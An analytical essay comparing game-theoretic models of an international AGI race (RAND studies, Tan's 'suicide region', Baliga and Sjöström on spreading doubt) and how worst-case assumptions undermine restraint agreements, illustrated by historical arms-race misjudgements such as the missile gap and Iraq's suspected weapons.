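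Katzke and Futerman also claim that the probability of compliance a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. They infer that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work. That probability does fall if *S* and *T* stay the same. With the decisive-loss stakes, lowering the value of a mutual race from 4 to −60 widens the gap from 6 to 70 and reduces the required probability from 98 to 95 per cent.

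But whatever makes a mutual race worse will probably affect *S* and *T* too. From the missile-like stakes to the shared-dangers stakes, the gap between the two equilibria also widens, from 6 to 70, yet the threshold rises from 33 to 50 per cent because the exploitation loss grows faster than the loss from a needless race. Katzke and Futerman could better argue that the dangers they describe would also hurt a state that races alone, which makes cheating on an honest rival less attractive. How far this lowers the threshold depends on how those dangers compare with the danger of being dominated, which the gap does not show.

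### RAND's model and its critics

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between an ordinary pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is usually less. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of developing AGI is *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

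By accelerating, a country improves its expected result, before counting the danger, by

*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

*G* is both what a country gains by racing while its rival complies, before subtracting the shared cost *c*, and what it loses by complying while its rival races. A needless race therefore has a net cost of *c* − *G*, and the trust threshold is *G* / *c*. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first. Then *G* is 24. If *c* is 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, each must be 80 per cent sure that the other will comply, and if *c* is 120, only 20 per cent sure.

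So the model can produce either game, despite the study's title. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. This is a judgement about how governments see the risks, and they do not estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*.

They also study a version in which the countries choose again and again until one develops AGI. If one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Leaving aside what the countries earn from AI along the way, mutual restraint then holds if

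*c* > *G* × the chance that AGI arrives before the other country responds

If *G* is 60 and *c* is 30, a single decision is a prisoner's dilemma. With repeated decisions, restraint can hold as long as a state that cheats has less than a 50% chance of finishing before its rival responds. Breakout time matters here for the same reason as in the inspection example. Income from AI along the way could make restraint easier to sustain if a slower pace earns more, or harder if it earns less. I expect it to earn less.

 

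Philip Root, also at RAND, starts from a gloomier model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In the model, a single round between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND studies, restraint therefore depends on how seriously governments take the shared dangers.

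The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the opposite conclusion from a very similar calculation. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that a state cannot deter a rival from building AGI the way it deters a nuclear attack, because it would be too late to retaliate if the rival secretly succeeded and kept control. Ash concluded that "the deterrence math doesn't work" unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

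The essay gives mutual restraint a value of 0, winning the race a value of *W* and losing it a value of −*W*. The winner has a probability *q* of losing control, which gives both sides a value of −*D*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. If *D* is nine times *W*, that happens once *q* is above 10 per cent. If *D* equals *W*, *q* must be above 50 per cent, which is Ash's figure. The essay differs from Ash largely on how much worse extinction is than defeat.

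The essay shows when an agreement is possible, but a government also needs to know how much trust it requires. In this model the threshold is

(1 − *q*)*W* / *qD*

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of doom (*q*) is 10 per cent, the threshold is 100 per cent, so the slightest doubt about the rival would justify racing. The threshold falls to 63 per cent when *q* is 15 per cent, and to 44 per cent when *q* is 20 per cent. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent would put the threshold anywhere between 100 and 33 per cent.

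The author also notes, correctly, that however bad losing is, it never turns this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse loss does raise the threshold. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at *q* = 20 per cent rises from 44 to 71 per cent. Ash's worry about being helpless against a successful cheat is therefore still a reason to demand more trust.

In RAND's model, by contrast, a greater fear of losing can create a prisoner's dilemma. If the value of coming second falls from 20 to −100, *G* rises from 24 to 60, and a shared cost of 30, which previously allowed restraint, is no longer enough. The results differ because restraint in the forum essay means that nobody builds superintelligence, so neither state can lose if both hold back. In RAND's model, restraint slows both countries but one of them still wins, so each has a reason to cheat to avoid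 coming second. An agreement that only slows the race may therefore be harder to keep than one that stops it.

Both calculations also assume that a state has a single set of interests. One reader of the essay objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. Such a leader would value winning far more than the public might. If doom were only twice as bad as winning was good, the risk of losing control would have to exceed 33 per cent before any agreement became possible.

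### When one state is ahead

So far the two rivals have been equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses is slower but safe. As in RAND's model, one state eventually wins even if both pause. The paper measures the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win, which it sets at 1.

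When the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, the model gives a prisoner's dilemma, or something close to it, if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it gives a trust dilemma, in which each state should pause only if it is sure enough that the other will pause too. Each must be 79 per cent sure when the harm is 2, but only 31 per cent sure when it is 4. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

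A lead can give the two states different interests. Suppose the harm from losing control is 3 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both go at the same pace. The leader should pause regardless of what the follower does, since it will probably still win and avoids the risk of causing a catastrophe itself. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. That gain outweighs the danger for the follower, so it will race however much it trusts the leader. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

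The follower's choice changes if losing is less bad. Suppose the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits. The follower then prefers to pause if the leader does, and it needs to be only 44 per cent sure that the leader will pause. A leader that promises to dominate everyone else gives its follower the strongest reason to race. If the leader could credibly promise to share the gains instead, restraint could become worthwhile for both.

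## What happens when both sides assume the worst

A rival tries to predict what a state will do and can often see what it does, so the rival's conduct can depend on the state's. A state that compares its confidence in the rival with its trust threshold doesn't account for this. Both of the main replies to the case for assuming the worst start from this dependence.

### A standard no rival can meet

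Suppose two governments have signed a restraint agreement, and each would keep it if it trusted the other. One then adopts the rule that, because a hidden AI project could be decisive, it must always assume the other is cheating, so it starts to race. If the other government learns of the rule, it should expect the first to race, and in a trust dilemma it should race too, even if it has never assumed the worst about anyone. If both follow the rule, each will race without needing to learn anything about the other, and the agreement will collapse even though both wanted to keep it.

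Better terms would not save the agreement. The government could send more inspectors, but if they found nothing, it would have to assume the rival had hidden its project well. It would treat an honest rival the same as a dishonest one, so the rival would gain nothing by complying or by opening its data centres to prove it was complying.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a similar problem. State A may soon gain a decisive advantage, and State B may attack first because it fears that A would use the advantage to end B's independence. Only A knows whether it would use its advantage this way. In older models, a state wants to prove that it will fight if challenged, but here A wants to prove that it will hold back. It can send a signal that changes what it would gain by exploiting its advantage. A promise alone would prove little, since a state bent on domination could make the same one.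 But if B assumes the worst whatever A does, no signal will reassure B, however much A gives up to send it, so A has no reason to send one.

Many people who talk about assuming the worst mean, more reasonably, that a government should demand strong evidence when the stakes are high. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that its rival is complying but needs to be 98 per cent sure before it will hold back. Inspectors search for a secret project, with a 90 per cent chance of finding one if it exists, and find nothing. Out of 100 such rivals, 70 would be complying and 30 cheating, and the search would expose 27 of the cheats. Of the 73 rivals that passed, 70 would be complying, so the government can now be about 96 per cent sure. If a second, equally good and independent search also found nothing, the government's confidence would rise above 99 per cent and it could hold back.

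If the government had started by assuming that all 100 were cheats, no number of clean searches could have changed its mind. The first reply is therefore very strong against worst-case estimates but much weaker against a high standard of proof. Poor inspections may also fail to meet a high standard, but the governments can try to improve the inspections.

### How doubt spreads

A high standard of proof can still cause trouble when both sides apply it. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

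Suppose neither of two governments knows how willing the other is to hold back. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being one that would race whatever happened. Otherwise, it would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. The confidence it needs, its trust threshold, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Both governments know these odds.

At first, each government sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival will race. A government with a threshold above 95 per cent will not hold back when it is only 95 per cent confident that its rival will do so. Such governments make up a twentieth of the remaining 95 per cent, so the expected share racing rises to 9.75 per cent. Governments with thresholds above 90.25 per cent now race as well, which brings the share to 14.3 per cent. Repeating the reasoning raises it to 18.5 per cent and eventually towards 100 per cent,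 passing half after 13 steps in all. Two careful governments could reason through these steps in an afternoon, before either had built anything. Starting with 1 per cent instead of 5 would give the same result in more steps.

If no threshold exceeds 50 per cent, every government outside the original 5 per cent is satisfied with 95 per cent confidence, and the share racing stays at 5 per cent. Racing can spread only if some governments demand near-certainty, because no others would be the first to join the original 5 per cent. To keep spreading, it also needs governments with thresholds between 50 per cent and near-certainty. If a tenth of the others demanded near-certainty and the rest had thresholds below 50 per cent, the share racing would rise to 14.5 per cent and stop.

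A government that assumes the worst skips all these steps. Even if no threshold exceeds 50 per cent, two governments that are each certain the other is racing will both race, which makes each one's belief true.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when doubt spreads in this way. In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, which includes the other goals its leader would have to give up, but not its rival's cost. A government that does not build while its rival does suffers a loss *d*, which is larger than any possible cost of building. Building alone brings a small gain. Governments whose costs are below that gain always build, and all the others would prefer that nobody did. Doubt spreads to every government if, for every possible cost *c*,

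share of governments with a cost of *c* or less ≥ *c* / *d*

Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition means roughly that if governments expect a 20 per cent chance that their rival will build, at least 20 per cent of them will build in response, and likewise for every other percentage. The share of governments that build is then never smaller than the share they feared, so nothing stops the building from spreading. An arms race is therefore certain, even if only a tiny share of governments would build whatever their rivals did.

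The condition holds if costs are spread evenly. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough, because a government with higher costs can then reasonably expect not to face one. It also fails if each side knows the other's costs fairly precisely. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, in which every state is either greedy or peaceful. Because no states fall in between, a few greedy ones don't give the peaceful ones a reason to arm.

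Doubts also stop spreading if just one side's preferences are common knowledge, provided that side would accept the small risk of meeting a government that always builds. A state might therefore calm both sides if it could convince everyone that it feared losing control of AI more than it wanted to win. But the multiplier condition is easier to meet when *d* is larger. If being left behind in AI would be decisive, *d* would be enormous, and doubts that would have died out among missile powers might spread to everyone.

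### What talks can do

Baliga and Sjöström found that talks can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero if governments that always build are rare enough. This holds even though no world court can enforce a promise to hold back, and every government will say whatever is most likely to make its rival hold back.

The solution has three types of government. Before deciding whether to build, each government sends its rival either a friendly or a hostile message. Normal governments build only if they are almost sure that the rival will. Fairly tough ones mainly want to do the same as the rival, and very tough ones build regardless of the message they receive.

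| Messages | Who sends them | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | Normal or very tough governments | Normal governments hold back, very tough ones build |
| Both hostile | Fairly tough governments | Neither builds |
| One friendly, one hostile | A fairly tough government and one of another type | Both build |

If both governments send hostile messages, the result is peace, because only fairly tough governments send them, and those governments are willing to hold back if the other does. They choose the hostile message because it removes all uncertainty about what the rival will do next. Very tough governments pretend to be friendly so that they can build while the rival does not.

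The messages work because a friendly one shows that the sender is not fairly tough. Without the messages, fairly tough governments would build out of fear of the very tough, and normal governments would build out of fear of both. After a friendly message, a normal government has only the very tough to worry about, and they are rare enough that the risk is worth taking.

Sometimes a normal government takes the risk of holding back while a very tough one builds. Baliga and Sjöström argue that talks cannot entirely prevent this, because a government that always builds will never admit it. Their example is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. If one such mistake about AI could be decisive, talks would be enough only if governments that always race were extremely rare. Talks are also useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

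Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, mention work by Acharya and Ramsay in which communication might not defuse tensions. Their own later model, about two states that dispute a territory, shows that fear does not always lead to aggression. A state that fears its rival becomes more aggressive if conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, but it backs down if conflict would be very damaging, as in the game of Chicken.

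But Baliga and Sjöström point out that this result depends on a state being able to avoid conflict by giving way. A state that gives way in an AI race may avoid a war, but it would still face the consequences if its rival lost control of its AI.

### How a worst-case estimate can make itself true

The first reply concerns two governments that reason the same way. The second applies even if only one assumes the worst and the other starts with an open mind.

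Suppose analysts in one country report, on thin evidence, that a rival is secretly racing. Their government responds by building data centres faster, recruiting researchers and putting their work under military secrecy. The rival's analysts notice but cannot tell whether the project is a precaution or a bid for domination, so their government speeds up too. The first country's analysts then see new data centres in the rival's territory and conclude that they were right. By then the evidence of a race is good, but the first government helped create it. That government could guard against this mistake by recording, before it speeds up, what it expects its rival to do if left alone.

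A rival may also react to public statements. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". A foreign analyst may not know how much such statements reveal about policy. The political scientist Sarah Kreps adds, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that private companies do much of the most advanced work and follow their own timetables. A company trying to beat a competitor could therefore alarm a foreign government even if its own government has not decided to race.

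The first state may even give its rival the means to race, because foreign spies could steal its research. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the United States started a project because it assumed its adversaries were racing, the project might supply them with technology they would otherwise lack.

### The suicide region

Some writers go further and argue that states will race even if they expect the race to end badly for them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument with a model first posted in December 2025. Two states are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader, the other is the follower, and the leader takes the whole prize. *V* is the value of AGI, *I* is the cost of the project, and *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe. If it is not safe, each state suffers a harm of *D*. Then:

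value of leading = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

value of following = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected harm, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, the project costs 8, each state would lose 400 in a disaster, and AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. For either state, deploying first is worth 80 − 80 − 8 = −8, and letting its rival deploy first is worth −80. The state therefore deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it covers every value of AGI between 10 and 110. A disaster twice as bad would not deter states from deploying, but it would extend the range in which they expect to lose by it to between 10 and 210.

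The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plain-language version of the argument. In it, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

The argument depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate, so the only alternative to leading is following. The comparison omits the outcome in which neither state deploys AGI, which would be worth 0 in the example.

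Once it is possible that nobody deploys, the harm no longer cancels out. Leading loses the state 8, while waiting loses it 80 if its rival goes ahead and nothing if its rival waits too. Waiting is therefore better only if the state is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will also wait. If the disaster is twice as bad, the state loses 88 by leading and 160 by waiting while its rival goes ahead, so it needs to be just over 45 per cent sure. A worse disaster does favour restraint, as long as waiting might mean that nobody deploys.

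These figures leave out the harm of being dominated by a rival, which is one of the main reasons for racing. A follower whose rival builds safe AGI gets 0, as if nothing had happened. If being dominated counted as a loss of 100, the original state would have to be 95 per cent sure instead of 90. Tan's model is therefore a serious warning about the last stage of a race, when a rival may be days from deploying AGI. It is much less informative about whether two states that are years from success have to reach that stage.

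Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where fear of disaster does restrain both sides. Disaster would be shared in both cases, but the calculations differ because a state that does not launch a nuclear attack is assumed to stay at peace, whereas one that does not deploy AGI is assumed to face a rival that does. With the same numbers, a successful nuclear strike would have to be worth more than 110 to justify the risk, while AGI needs to be worth only 10.

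The harm also cancels out because the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys the AGI. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses and still wins is safe, so pausing makes the world safer even if the rival does not pause.

Tan considers a state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, and a disaster would mean a loss of 400 points, the difference adds 40 points to the value of going first. Both states may believe this about each other, though they cannot both be right. A limited AI accident that frightened everyone might then speed up the race, because each government would be more anxious to keep AGI from careless rivals. By the same calculation, a state that thought its rival was more careful would be more willing to let it go first. Assuming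 the worst about a rival's safety standards can therefore encourage a race as much as assuming the worst about its intentions.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they do not change what a state gets by leading or following. Tan proposes instead that the leader share the value of AGI with the follower. In the example, the leader would have to give the follower about 48 per cent of that value before it would wait as long as is best for both states together. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and a follower that assumed the worst would expect it to. A pause can also work without changing the payoffs if it makes the rival less likely to deploy AGI while the state waits. Tan accepts that reliable inspection could do this while neither side is close to AGI.

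### When an agreement makes matters worse

Inspection might have the opposite effect near the end of the race. Tan warns that a state might rush out an unsafe system if it learned that its rival was almost ready. An agreement could then keep both sides calm for years and still end in a rush to finish first. An unstable agreement might be worse than none if it led an honest state to fall behind just before its rival broke away.

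*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this danger for agreements that use specially designed AI chips. It suggests asking which type of agreement would least increase a state's chance of winning if that state broke it first. Suppose each side would have a 50 per cent chance of winning an open race. An honest state would lose little by signing if cheating raised its rival's chance to 55 per cent, but it would lose much more if cheating raised that chance to 80 per cent.

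A tighter agreement is not always safer by this measure. States could have inspectors check how chips are used, or they could build the rules into the chips themselves. An agreement based on inspection may look easier to break suddenly, but built-in rules could give a cheating state longer to build a lead. If it has secretly learned how to disable the rules in its chips, its rival may need a long time to disable those in its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also points out that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that breaks it gives up more safety.

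Holding back may also achieve nothing if the rival has already decided to race. The loop in which each side's estimate of the other leads it to accelerate does not explain such a rival's conduct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think opponents are "substantially less likely" to race if a state refrains, but they do not quantify this. A rival determined to race can still usually go faster by spending more or testing less, so a state that accelerates may make a race more dangerous even if it did not start it.

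Kreps agrees that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival has or intends. But she thinks the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, so moving through it faster could make the world more stable. Once it arrives, AGI might help governments predict how the other side would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that they misread each other less often.

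Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that one side will make a disastrous misjudgement. The risk is 33 per cent over 20 years but less than 10 per cent over 5. Shortening the period from 20 years to 5 would therefore reduce the total risk even if it made each year considerably more dangerous. If it made each year four times as dangerous, however, the risk over 5 years would be 34 per cent, slightly more than over the original 20.

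Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of the murky period remains to be cut short. He also expects competition to make each year more dangerous. He writes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

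Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress, for example through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may be at a disadvantage. A government that assumed the worst would be especially unwilling to take that risk. Her argument therefore supports fast and open development, but not a secret race by a state that fears its rival is racing secretly too.

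### When a state can influence its rival

If every government assumed the worst, no restraint agreement could last. But each government chooses only its own policy, so this harm to agreements gives it a reason to avoid worst-case planning only if its choice influences its rival. If the rival would do the same thing in any case, the government should decide by comparing its confidence in the rival with its trust threshold.

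The shared-dangers example above shows how a state's influence over its rival can change its best choice. Mutual restraint was worth 10, racing alone −30, a mutual race −60 and holding back alone −100. Suppose a state is 40 per cent sure that its rival will hold back if the state does. Holding back is then worth −56. If the rival ignores what the state does, racing is worth −48, so the state should race. If the rival is certain to respond to racing by racing too, racing is worth −60, so the state should hold back. The confidence needed to justify holding back is 50 per cent in the first case and about 36 per cent in the second.

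When a decisive loss is at stake, the same influence lowers the threshold only from 98 per cent to 95. A government that sees the stakes this way fears domination above all and considers a mutual race fairly harmless, so it loses little by provoking one. The second reply is therefore much more persuasive to a government that takes war and loss of control seriously.

Influence also depends on what the rival can see and how it interprets what it sees. Protecting AI models against theft may hardly alarm a rival, while a national project to reach superintelligence first could alarm it a great deal. Keeping the project secret would avoid provoking the rival only until the secret came out, and the rival would then have good evidence that it had been right to assume the worst.

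## Worst-case estimates in earlier arms competitions

Governments have often had to guess what weapons a rival was hiding, and historians can now check some of those guesses. American officials overestimated the threat from a German atomic bomb, Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons, but underestimated the threat from Soviet biological weapons.

### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Germany began an official uranium research programme in April 1939 and banned uranium exports. Its armies then captured uranium in Belgium and, in Norway, the world's largest producer of heavy water, a material for reactors. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the scientists and administrators of the Manhattan Project firmly believed for most of the war that they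 were racing Germany to the bomb. They had little information about German progress beyond rumours.

The fear that Nazi Germany would build the atomic bomb first comes closest to the fear of a decisive advantage in AI. If Hitler alone had obtained atomic bombs during World War II, he might have forced his enemies to surrender one after another.

Germany had no large atomic bomb project. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Hitler decided against a crash programme. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the budget of Germany's wartime nuclear research at about 10 million marks, while its V-2 rocket programme cost 2 billion. When Germany surrendered, its scientists had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's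 team had managed in Chicago in December 1942.

Historians disagree about whether Germany tried to build a bomb. The Department of Energy describes a weapons programme that languished. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started one, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function, something two physicists in Britain did within days in 1940. But they also think that Germany would have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, so the early fear was not foolish, even though it was mistaken.

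Some evidence that Germany had no crash programme to build a bomb was available during the war. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, so they evidently had time for other work. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, studied the German journals and concluded that there was no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, discussed a German paper that suggested ignorance of a decisive point, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned. His caution was reasonable, but no paper can count as evidence against a bomb project if knowledgeable papers are treated as signs of one and ignorant papers as possible disguises.

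Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, whose investigators followed the Allied armies across Europe. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, wrote that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 were "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. According to the Department of Energy, the last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

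The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that it did greater harm by bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner and giving Soviet spies secrets that helped Stalin build his own bomb quickly. Yet they accept that the scientists were right to urge the project in 1942, given how little those scientists knew. If the fear of a German bomb had been correct, a government that waited for proof might have lost the war. The United States and Germany were also already fighting, so they had no agreement on restraint that the project could destroy.

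The harder decision came after Strasbourg, when the original reason for the project had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave in late 1944, but almost everyone else stayed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, saying that March that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, writes that the goal gradually shifted from building a deterrent to a first-strike weapon as attention moved from Germany to Japan.

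So the United States started the project out of fear of a rival, but kept it going even when it knew that Germany would not have a bomb. In terms of the two games, it had come to prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, at least while the war with Japan continued.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American experts concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States and might then blackmail the West or destroy most American bombers on the ground. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

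The table compares forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers with what analysts later concluded. The 1957 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the 1960 figures from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Forecast made in | For | CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
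| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | Not given | 2 deployed by the end of 1960 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 10–25, in a new estimate of September 1961 |
| 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 75–125, in a new forecast of September 1961 |

Both September 1961 figures were sharp reductions and come from a declassified intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, insisting that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at RAND and remembered an even lower official figure from that year, four missiles.

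One cause of the error was that Americans confused what the Soviets could do with what they would do. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association explains that analysts projected how many missiles Soviet factories might produce, and politicians compared the result with the number the United States actually planned to build. The Pentagon did not begin to estimate what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, they deployed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and American analysts had estimated those fairly well.

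Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the error worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power". A government that assumes the worst is easy to bluff, and Belfield and Ruhl cite a warning by the AI expert Missy Cummings that AI advances are also relatively easy to fake. She warned that other countries might spend heavily trying to copy abilities nobody has.

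Robert McNamara looked into the supposed missile gap as soon as he became Secretary of Defense in January 1961. In the WGBH television interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled finding within about four weeks that the gap was in America's favour. The United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. *Blundering into Disaster* (McNamara, 1987) gives the American figure for 1962 as about 5,000. Most of these weapons were on bombers, but he believed the United States was ahead in missiles too. He also thought the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith, from very little information.

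How much harm the mistake did is less clear. Belfield and Ruhl blame it for a sprint that hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the United States was already developing ICBMs before the scare, and its first became operational in September 1959. McNamara also went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles after he knew the gap did not exist. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes the crisis to the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the timing.

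A large American lead was also dangerous. McNamara recalled that some officers in Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and missiles, wanted a plan to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He said that he and President Kennedy rejected the idea. He thought it possible that Soviet leaders feared such an attack and sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to strengthen their ability to retaliate. If so, the American lead, enlarged in response to an imaginary Soviet one, helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

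### Iraq's suspected weapons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors discovered after the war that it was much more advanced than they had expected, and analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake.

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought that it had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if left unchecked. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were a central piece of the evidence, but the Energy Department's experts doubted that they were meant for enriching uranium.

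Analysts assessing Iraq's weapons programmes went further than the one percent doctrine, under which a government acts as if an unlikely threat were certain. They presented their suspicions as findings, so officials could no longer see how weak some of the evidence was. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

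After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition's own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles, only some old munitions from before 1991. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb judged that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. It found that analysts had accepted information that fitted their theory and discounted information that contradicted it.

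Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. The estimate was central to American leaders' public case for invading, but they had other reasons too, so not every death can be attributed to it. Iraq could never have gained a decisive advantage over the United States, but the case is still relevant because officials took reassuring evidence from inspections as a sign of successful concealment.

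### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian organisation. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

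In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and said so publicly in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

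A worst-case estimate of Soviet conduct would therefore have been correct from the start. Yet the cheating did not give the Soviet Union dominance, mainly because the United States still had its nuclear weapons. Anthrax takes days to kill and cannot disable a missile in its silo or reach the crew of a submarine at sea, so a Soviet biological attack would have left the American second strike intact. The effects would also have depended on the weather, and a contagious disease might have spread back to Soviet territory. Soviet leaders also could not threaten other countries with the weapons without revealing that they had broken the treaty.

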